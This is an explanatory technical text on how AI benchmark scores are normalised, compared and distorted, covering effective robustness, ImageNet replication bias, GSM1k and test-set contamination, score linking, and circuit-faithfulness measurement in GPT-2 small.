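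The standard deviation has the same role as the gap between floor and ceiling. If every model in the bag had a pass rate close to 95 per cent, a difference of one point could produce a very large Z-score, and if all the rates were identical, the formula would divide by zero. The developers therefore set a minimum for the standard deviation. When the models have very similar pass rates, the size of the Z-score depends on this minimum, which is a judgement about uncertainty, not a measurement.

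A model can also have a good Z-score despite a poor pass rate. If the bag has a mean of 15 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 30 per cent of the time has a Z-score of +1.5, even though 70 per cent of the attacks succeed. garak therefore grades the pass rate and the Z-score separately and uses the worse grade in the overall score. According to its user guidance, a result is low if the pass rate is below 40 per cent or the Z-score is below −0.125.

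*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, divides a system's percentage of unsafe responses by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of at least 1.5 but below 3 earns "Fair". A system with 2 per cent unsafe responses would therefore be "Very Good" against a reference of 4 per cent but "Fair" against a reference of 1 per cent. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which is at most 0.1 per cent unsafe responses.

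### Effective robustness

A group average ignores what else is known about a model. If a model does well on a standard test, it should also do fairly well on a harder version of that test, and its score there is notable only if it is higher than expected. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, built a measure on this idea. They give the example of two models:

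| Model | Standard test | Shifted test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, whose images come from a different distribution, but only because it started from a much higher accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on the shifted test and the accuracy that other models would lead one to expect:

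effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

Here β is a line fitted to other models' results. If the line predicted 0.68 for model A and 0.80 for model B, their effective robustness would be +0.07 and −0.04.

Taori and colleagues fitted the line to 78 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with no special measures to make them robust. They first converted each accuracy x to ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), the logit scale, on which the relationship is close to a straight line. The line predicted accuracies on ImageNetV2, a later replication of the ImageNet test, almost perfectly. Most techniques for making models robust had little or no effect beyond what the line predicted. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, which scored up to about two percentage points above the line, but another model trained on 300 million images scored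 slightly below it.

Effective robustness doesn't divide by a gap between two scores, so a narrow gap can't magnify errors. But any error in the line's prediction carries over in full to the result, and a straight line does not always fit. For example, ImageNet-A consists of images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score close to chance on these images, while among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a broader study of such trends, also found distribution shifts where the trend is not linear.

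A technique with positive effective robustness is not necessarily useful, since the technique may lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one shifted test, which uses neighbouring video frames. Yet this training reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on the shifted test by an average of 8.5 points.

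Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. With ImageNet as the standard test, the CLIP models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line, so they appeared more robust. The ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC instead. In both cases, the models that appeared more robust were those whose training data did not match the standard test. These models do worse on that test, so the line predicts a lower accuracy on the shifted test, which is easier to exceed.

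Shi and colleagues address this by using two standard tests, one for each source of training data, and fitting a plane instead of a line. The average effective robustness of the YFCC models then fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, and that of CLIP models trained on another collection, LAION, fell from 5.96 points to approximately zero. In the comparison with LAION models, the plane explained 98.2% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of objects, while the line explained 21.6%. Downloaded LAION models that had not been used to fit the plane still scored 7.49 points higher on ImageNet-R than the plane predicted, compared with 39.80 points higher than the line predicted.

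Researchers disagree about how much of CLIP's performance on unusual images comes from similar images in its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) concludes that sketches and other renditions in the training data largely explain CLIP's strong results on such images. *Feature contamination* (2024), however, cites experiments in which CLIP kept much of its robustness after researchers removed training images similar to the test images. The two findings may be compatible, since removing those images could still leave many other sketches in the data.

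Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing each model's training data, so it does not apply directly to models whose training data is private. It also assumes that the two standard tests are closer to each other than to the shifted test. If a model's training data includes many images like those in the shifted test, that test may no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar images.

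## Why the same model scores differently on another distribution

A model will usually score higher on a test with more easy questions, so comparing two models across different tests can put them in the wrong order. This can happen even if the scores are rescaled, because rescaling does not change which questions they came from.

Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of easy items and 50 per cent of hard ones correctly. Its developer publishes a score of 0.78, from a test on which 70 per cent of the items are easy. Another team runs model B on a version with only 40 per cent easy items. Model B is better on both types of item, but it scores 0.698 overall, which looks worse than A's published value.

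| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Score on 70% easy, 30% hard | Score on 40% easy, 60% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.809 | 0.698 |

The overall score is an average of the accuracies on each type, weighted by the share of items of that type:

score = (share easy × accuracy on easy) + (share hard × accuracy on hard)

Reweighting keeps the accuracies and replaces the shares, so both scores refer to the same mix. B scores higher on both mixes in the table. B being the better model contributes +0.038 to the misleading gap of −0.082 between 0.698 and 0.78, and its harder test contributes −0.12.

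B scores higher on every mix because it is more accurate on both types. When each of two models is better on a different type, which one scores higher depends on the mix. A model C with accuracies of 0.86 and 0.56 would score 0.77 on the easier mix, just below A, and 0.68 on the harder one, just above A. The two would tie if 60 per cent of the items were easy. No mix is neutral in such a case, and the best choice is the mix closest to the intended use.

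### When reweighting fails

Reweighting needs a record of each item's type. If the second team kept only the total of 0.698, nobody can work out what B would have scored on the easier mix.

Reweighting also needs items of every type. If B's test had contained no hard items, B's score on the 70/30 mix could be anything from 0.644 to 0.944, depending on how B would have done on them. With only a few hard items, the estimate would still be imprecise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of testing an automatic code grader on items that are 95 per cent routine, 3 per cent borderline and 2 per cent defective. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Taking 40 items of each kind gives a steadier estimate for defects, but the plain average then doesn't reflect the grader's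 accuracy on its normal mix of work. If the grader were right on 95, 60 and 50 per cent of the three kinds, the plain average would be 68 per cent and the reweighted average 93 per cent.

Even with plenty of items, reweighting assumes that a model is equally accurate on each type of item in both tests. This assumption fails if the types are too broad, for example if the "hard" items on one test are much harder than the "hard" items on the other.

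### Comparable estimands and valid measurements

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of success rates is meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands are comparable, and measurement validity, which means that each score measures its estimand.

Researchers who compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on standard care are comparing different quantities, even if the hospitals recorded every death correctly. Comparing 0.698 with 0.78 has the same fault, though each score may be a good estimate of accuracy on its own mix of items. Good records can make it possible to fix both comparisons. If the trial kept the date of each death, the researchers could compute two-year survival for both groups. Similarly, a record of item types makes it possible to reweight the scores to a common mix.

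Even when two studies try to measure the same quantity, one can measure it wrongly. If two hospitals report three-year survival but one counts patients it has lost touch with as survivors, its rate will be too high. Similarly, if a language model's training data included the test questions, its score may overstate how well it answers new questions of the same kind.

A comparison that meets both conditions can still fail to support the claim people want to make. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that whether a treatment is "superior" may also depend on its side effects, its cost and how many patients can get it.

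### The ImageNet replication

The best-known attempt to match a test's distribution from scratch concerns ImageNet. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving image classifiers against the same test images, and many suspected that the models had become adapted to those images in particular. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could:

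1. They collected candidate images from Flickr, the original source, using similar search queries and images uploaded in a similar period.
2. They showed grids of 48 images to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who selected the images that belonged to a given class, such as "goldfish". At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also included some of the original test images.
3. They computed each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
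4. For each class, they sampled ten candidates whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the original images. If 40 per cent of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that range.
5. They reviewed the resulting 10,000 images by hand and removed any with wrong labels.

Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and that of AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent. When the right label could appear anywhere in a model's top five guesses, the best model's loss equalled about five years of progress in the field.

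The ranking hardly changed, however. The model that had been first came third and the one that had been fourth came first, while AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Sampling noise, at about one percentage point for 10,000 images, was too small to explain it. If the models had adapted to the original images, recent models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, but each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. They favoured the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not exclude a form of adaptation that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

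To see how much the choice of images mattered, they drew two more test sets from the same candidates:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images from one source, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. Selection frequency also doesn't explain why the matched images were much harder than the original ones. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched images should have been slightly easier.

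### How noisy matching made the new test harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching step. With about ten workers per image, the observed selection frequency is a rough estimate of the true frequency, the share of all such workers who would select the image. Matching on these estimates introduces a bias even though they are right on average.

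This is like matching a pile of trick coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. Those fair coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads about half the time on the next ten flips.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the same thing can happen with images. Suppose every image is either clear, in which case 90 per cent of workers would select it, or unclear, in which case 60 per cent would. Clear images make up 80 per cent of the original test, because its creators had already filtered it, but only 20 per cent of the new candidates. Ten workers judge each of 1,000 original images and 1,000 candidates.

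1. The chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten is 0.194 for a clear image and 0.121 for an unclear one.
2. Among the original images, about 155 of the 800 clear ones and 24 of the 200 unclear ones get eight votes.
3. Among the candidates, about 39 of the 200 clear ones and 97 of the 800 unclear ones get eight votes.
4. Matching replaces an original image that got eight votes with a candidate that got eight votes. But 87 per cent of these originals are clear, compared with 29 per cent of these candidates.
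5. The true selection frequency therefore averages 0.86 for the originals and 0.69 for the candidates, although both have an observed frequency of 0.8.

Most of the candidates with eight votes are unclear images that happened to get more votes than usual. If ten new workers judged them, the images' average vote count would regress towards the mean of the candidate pool.

Repeating the calculation for every possible number of votes gives a new test set in which 54 per cent of the images are clear, instead of 80 per cent. If a model classifies 85 per cent of clear images and 50 per cent of unclear ones correctly, its accuracy drops from 0.78 to 0.69. The matching has changed the mix of easy and hard images, but this change can't be seen in the observed frequencies.

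More workers reduce the bias. Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a common family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α + 1 and β for the original images and α and β for the candidates. With n workers per image, the matched set is a blend of the two distributions:

share with the original distribution = n ÷ (n + α + β)

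The rest of the set has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. No finite number of workers gives a share of 100 per cent. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71 per cent with ten workers and 91 per cent with 40.

To test this explanation on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image, mixing original and new test images in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. In the earlier experiment, the new images had scored slightly higher, at 73 per cent compared with 71 per cent for the originals.

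Both averages rose, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute to changes such as stricter screening of workers. To make sure that these changes had not caused the reversal, they returned to the votes from the first experiment and matched images using five votes instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes was responsible.

Reweighting the new images to match the original images' selection frequencies, using the frequencies observed from 40 workers, reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allowed for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. About 8 of the original 11.7 points therefore came from a difference in selection frequency that the matching was supposed to remove.

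The correction also weakens one argument against adaptation. The slope of the line relating the two accuracies fell to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better models gain more on the new test than on the old one. Still, strong adaptation would produce diminishing returns, and a slope of 1 does not show them.

The cause of the remaining 3.6 points is unknown, and the figure depends on the statistical model. Some workers select images more readily than others, and this variation, which the model doesn't include, could explain more of the drop. Also, two sets of judges approved the original images, one when ImageNet was built and one during the replication, while only the second set approved the new images. If the two sets had slightly different standards, the original images would tend to be clearer examples of their classes.

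### GSM1k

Leaked questions are a more direct problem for language models, since they learn from text collected across the web. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is freely available online. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K, without help from language models.

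Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a certain number of solution steps and wrote a new problem with that number of steps. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers had nearly the same distribution in both sets. The bias in the ImageNet replication is less of a concern here. The writers worked to a specification, and the size of an answer is known exactly, whereas Recht and colleagues had filtered a large pool using a noisy estimate. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues made three further checks:

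- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k. People picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- Two older language models, which could not have learned from GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence in the case of GPT-2, whose largest version solved less than 1 per cent of either set.

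Zhang and colleagues tested dozens of models on both sets with the same software and prompt, then repeated the tests with a second prompt. These are some of the results, in per cent and percentage points:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
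| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +3.8 | −0.1 |

Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same. A harder test would probably have lowered the leading models' scores too, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the drops. Results for individual models are less certain because they can change with the prompt. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL gained three points with the first prompt and lost more than six with the second, although the general pattern across families was similar with both.

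Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model had only memorised answers. A drop also doesn't prove that the test questions had leaked. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite assigning the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, without training on the test itself.

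The leading models' scores may have held steady because their developers kept test questions out of the training data, or because the models reason well enough that leaked questions make little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large's score held steady when those of the other models in its family did not, and it seems unlikely that the company kept test questions out of the training data for only its largest model.

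### Altered and leaked tests in 2026

The amount of leakage in GSM1k is unknown. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) controlled it by training models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewording the questions or changing their numbers reduced accuracy to the level of models that had never seen the test, however many copies the training text contained. The gain from leakage in these models was therefore memorisation. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study kept most of their accuracy on new problems, which suggests that they had also learned some arithmetic.

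*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports larger drops for coding agents. Two agents attempted 89 programming tasks and versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. The paper interprets this as a sign of overfitting to familiar tasks, but changing a task's requirements may also make it harder. The drops would be stronger evidence of overfitting if people, or agents that had never seen the originals, did equally well on both versions.

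The same paper has more direct evidence of leakage. The researchers gave models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions with their answers, reproducing 80.1 per cent of the GSM8K test set across all runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8 per cent. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 per cent. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of four models.

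ERNIE's rescored result of 17.2 per cent gives no credit for leaked questions, even those the model could have solved anyway, so it is not an estimate of how ERNIE would do on new problems. ERNIE did not reproduce 19.9 per cent of the GSM8K questions, and it must have answered about 86 per cent of those correctly to get that score. The 86 per cent is not a reliable estimate either, because those questions may also have been in the training data or may be easier than the rest. A newly written set like GSM1k would be a better test.

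### Linking through shared items

Exam boards have a similar problem, because they need new questions every year but want marks to mean the same from year to year. One solution is to repeat some questions from one year's exam in the next. These shared questions are called anchor items, and using them to put two tests on one scale is called linking. For benchmarks, linking can be an alternative to full re-measurement when a developer has withdrawn an old model, provided someone kept the model's answers to each item.

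Linking needs a model of how skill and difficulty produce right answers. Recht and colleagues use a suitable one to illustrate why accuracies on two tests can follow a simple line. In this model, the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If difficulty on a test is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model with skill s has an expected score of

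Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(1 + σ²))

Suppose that several models take an old test and several others take a new one, with some anchor items in both. Linking then works as follows:

1. Estimate skills and difficulties separately for each test, setting the average difficulty of each test to zero. A skill of 0.5 on one scale does not yet mean the same as 0.5 on the other.
2. Find the average difficulty of the anchors on each scale. Say it is 0.3 on the old scale and −0.4 on the new one, so the anchors are harder than the average old item but easier than the average new item.
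3. The anchors are the same items, so the scales differ by 0.7. Add 0.7 to every skill estimate from the new test to express it on the old scale. (A fuller version also allows for a difference in units.)

If old model A has a skill of 0.8 on the old test's scale, new model B has a skill of 0.2 on the new test's scale, and σ is 0.75 on both tests, their expected scores are 0.74 and 0.56. B's skill is 0.9 on the old scale, so its expected score on the old test is 0.76, which makes it slightly better than A. This comparison doesn't require running either model on the other's test.

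This assumes that the anchors resemble the rest of the test in content, that both tests measure the same ability, and that the prompts and scoring are the same. Most importantly, the anchors must be as hard for a new model as for an old model of the same skill. This is doubtful for public benchmarks, because newer models have had more opportunity to learn the old questions. If leakage lowered the anchors' average estimated difficulty on the new scale from −0.4 to −0.8, the shift would be 1.1 instead of 0.7. B's expected score on the old test would then be 0.85, which would overstate the newer model's ability.

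The ImageNet studies can be linked through the original images, which workers judged in both experiments. The average selection frequency of these images rose from 71 to 85 per cent. The images had not changed, so the workers or the setup must have. If the new images' frequency rose by the same 14 points, their 80.7 per cent in the second experiment corresponds to about 67 per cent in the first, where the recorded value was 73. We would expect this excess if the chosen images had been lucky in the first round of votes.

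Running the same models on both tests can also link the two sets of scores. By Recht and colleagues' line, for example, a classifier with 65 per cent accuracy on the new images should have about 77 per cent on the original ones. But that line was fitted to classifiers trained mainly on ImageNet, and Shi and colleagues' results for CLIP show that such a line can be badly wrong for models with other training data.

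Researchers can check the anchors by comparing them individually after the shift. If one has become much easier than the others, it may have leaked, and they can remove it and repeat the calculation. The check fails if all the anchors leaked to a similar extent, since they would still agree with one another. Keeping questions secret offers some protection. Scale Labs, part of the company that commissioned GSM1k, says only 50 of the benchmark's questions were public at first. But Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to commercial providers to test their models, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

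## Circuit faithfulness and the 87 percent reference value

The 87 per cent that *Mechanistic Validity* uses as a reference value for other circuits comes from one experiment on GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model does indirect object identification (IOI), which here means ending a sentence with "Mary" when the sentence has already named John twice and Mary once. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word position to another. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer the model away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

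They then measured how much of the behaviour these heads could produce alone:

1. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects and averaged the full model's logit difference over the results. It was 3.56.
2. They filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have no right answer.
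3. For every head outside the circuit, they averaged the activation at each word position over the three-name prompts, one template at a time.
4. They ran the original sentences again with these averages in place of the heads' own activations. The logit difference fell by 0.46, which leaves 3.10, or 87 per cent of 3.56.

The three-name prompts matter because every ordinary prompt repeats a name. An average over ordinary prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is a clue to the answer.

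Wang and colleagues left the model's MLPs running in this test, so the 87 per cent is the combined score of the circuit's 26 attention heads and every MLP. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

The ratio also doesn't subtract the average logit difference that would remain if every attention head were replaced by averages, but this should matter little here. Only attention heads move information between positions, so nothing at the end of the sentence would then depend on which names the prompt contained, and the average logit difference should be close to zero.

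A high faithfulness score isn't unique to this circuit. Wang and colleagues found comparable faithfulness in a smaller circuit without the heads that work against the right answer or the backup heads that take over when the usual name-copying heads fail. They therefore added a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. For some sets of heads, the logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, which is also 87 per cent of 3.56. This second 87 per cent measures a failure of the circuit, so anyone citing the percentage needs to check which result it refers to.

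### The ceiling depends on the prompts and the scoring

The full model's logit difference of 3.56 holds only for these templates. It dropped to 1.23 when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day". A circuit that still scored 3.10 on these prompts would have a faithfulness of 252 percent.

Published accuracies for GPT-2 small on this task differ too. Wang and colleagues report 99.3 per cent, Mueller and colleagues report 92 per cent in MIB, their benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent, which it describes as within the expected range. The first figure counts how often the model ranks the right name above the other name in the sentence. The second counts how often the right name is the model's top prediction, ahead of words such as "the" or "him". The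 prompts differ as well, so the three accuracies do not show that anyone made a mistake. But a team that measured 85 per cent could call its result unusually low or high, depending on which figure it used as a reference value.

### Six choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues, who found that seven earlier works had each measured circuits differently, divide the procedure into six choices:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues' test | Alternatives |
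|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Attention heads | Heads and MLPs, neurons, whole layers |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output (a node) | One connection between units (an edge), or a complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Average over three-name prompts | Zero, random noise, the activation from one other prompt |
| Word positions | Those the circuit specifies | All positions |
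| Direction | Remove information from a normal run | Restore information to a run on an altered prompt |
| Set of units | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit itself |

The last two choices determine what counts as success. If researchers ablate everything outside a good circuit, the model's performance should stay intact. If they ablate the circuit itself, performance should collapse. Restoring the circuit's normal activations while the model runs on an altered prompt should recover the right answer, and restoring everything except the circuit should not.

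The study of the Greater-Than circuit and a study of automatic circuit discovery made the same choices, except that the first replaced paths and the second replaced edges. Within their own work, Wang and colleagues found their circuit by replacing paths but tested it by replacing nodes.

### The re-measured values

Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit again under different choices. They present most of the results as plots, and the directions are clearer than the exact values:

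| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100 per cent and an average close to 150 |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at all word positions | Consistently lower |
| Separate the two name orders | Higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence than when it comes second |
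| Average over more three-name prompts | Steadily higher |
| Average the prompts' ratios instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The edge result fits the original claim least well. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a diagram with particular connections between heads. Replacing nodes leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those missing from the diagram. Replacing edges removes these extra connections, so it tests the diagram more directly. With them removed, the score rises far above the full model's, which suggests that some of them normally suppress the right answer.

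According to Miller and colleagues, the original test used about seven three-name prompts per template, and faithfulness keeps rising as that number increases. An average over so few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them, which may push the model towards wrong answers. The small number may have been an accident. A released version of the code divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates, so a request for 100 would leave about seven for each. That version did not produce the published figure, but the original code may have divided them the same way.

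The last row of the table concerns arithmetic alone. Wang and colleagues divided one average by another:

faithfulness = (average logit difference of the circuit) ÷ (average logit difference of the full model)

The alternative is to compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 6, 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4.8, 3.2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 90 per cent. The ratios for the individual prompts are 80, 80 and 300 per cent, which average 153 per cent. The third prompt dominates because the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal there, so the denominator is small. In the real data, a few prompts had ratios of tens of thousands of per cent.

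Dividing the averages is more stable but doesn't show how much faithfulness varies between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit overshoots the full model on some prompts and falls short on others. Miller and colleagues argue that a good explanation should have a low spread as well as a good average, and they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

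Mechanistic Validity states that some of the re-measured values fall "below 50%". The text of Miller and colleagues' paper doesn't give that figure. It mentions scores above 100 per cent and below 0 per cent, and with such a wide spread, many individual prompts probably scored below 50 per cent. It is less clear whether the average was below 50 per cent under any of their procedures, and the site should specify which procedure it means. An average below 50 per cent is better supported in a different test.

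### Causal scrubbing

Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing. In this method, researchers replace activations with others that should not change the output if their hypothesis is correct. For example, if they claim that a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation for one even number with its activation for another should leave the output the same.

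Variengien tested the IOI circuit by letting information about the real prompt flow only along paths in the diagram. Every other path carried activations from a prompt with the same template and random names. With all MLPs allowed on every path, the logit difference was 1.85, half of the original. In a stricter version that also limited which MLPs were allowed, it was 0.83, or 22 per cent of the original.

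Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points, but the averages are more certain. With 100 prompts, the 95 per cent intervals would be roughly 39 to 61 per cent for the first version and 9 to 35 per cent for the second, both well below 87 per cent.

Variengien said the scores were lower because replacing activations with those from random prompts does more damage than replacing them with averages, and because scrubbing restricts whole paths. Wang and colleagues ablated nodes, so a head in the circuit could still receive information by a route missing from the diagram. Variengien concluded that many further paths matter and that the explanation was weaker than the 87 per cent figure had suggested, but not weak enough to cast serious doubt on the main claims.

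Edge ablation and causal scrubbing are both stricter than the original test, but edge ablation raised the score to about 150 per cent and causal scrubbing lowered it to 22 per cent. Subtracting some amount for leniency therefore cannot correct the 87 per cent figure.

### When a circuit beats the full model

A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 100 percent, although earlier work treats the full model's score as a ceiling. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348 percent. They studied how Pythia-70m, a small language model, reads sentences that are ambiguous at first. A comma following "After the politician signed the bill" would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would mean that "the bill" begins a new clause. The circuit of 65 sparse-autoencoder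 latents had a preference between the two continuations about three and a half times as strong as the full model's.

Hanna and Mueller do not treat this as a success. The full model contains components that favour each reading, and they think the circuit left out many that favour the first. When they lowered the threshold for including latents, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unevenly. A circuit for a related kind of sentence had a faithfulness of only 0.20. Both circuits are poor copies of the model. If faithfulness means reproducing what the model does, the target is 1, and a circuit can score too high as well as too low.

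Part of the 3.48 may come from the way Hanna and Mueller averaged the ratios of individual sentences. There were only 24 sentences of this kind, so if the model was nearly indifferent between the continuations on a few of them, those few could have raised the average a lot. The average moved towards 1 as the circuit grew, which supports their explanation, but a ratio of averages would help separate the two effects.

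The floor can also depend on the ablation. In another of Miller and colleagues' cases, a larger Pythia model must name which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything was ablated to averages, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance. When the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations pointed to a wrong answer. A circuit with 30 percent accuracy would be at chance in the first test and well above the floor in the second.

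### How MIB fixes the procedure

If the procedure can change a score this much, two methods for finding circuits are comparable only when both are scored with the same procedure. MIB keeps the procedure constant by supplying the prompts, the replacement activations and the scoring. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, a second prompt from which the replacement activations come. Mueller and colleagues fix these pairs because the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, replacing one name with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than whether it prefers the right name to the other name in the sentence. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on private prompts, and the private IOI prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public test or training data.

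Faithfulness in MIB is a normalised score. The ceiling is the full model's logit difference, and the floor is the logit difference with every component ablated.

Mueller and colleagues also wanted to avoid judging a method by a single circuit, because researchers choose the circuit's size. They evaluate each method's circuits at sizes from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent of the model's connections and summarise the results with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness were 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for circuits that matched the model perfectly, but CMD would be 0.5.

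A circuit that scores well on one measure may score badly on the other. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. The method with the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 2.43, and its CMD was 0.03. The same series of circuits could not have produced both scores, because if faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The method must have chosen different connections for each measure, and for CPR it presumably left out those that work against the right answer. A CPR above 1 is therefore a good result if the goal is to find the components that help with a task, but not if the goal is to learn how the model actually does it.

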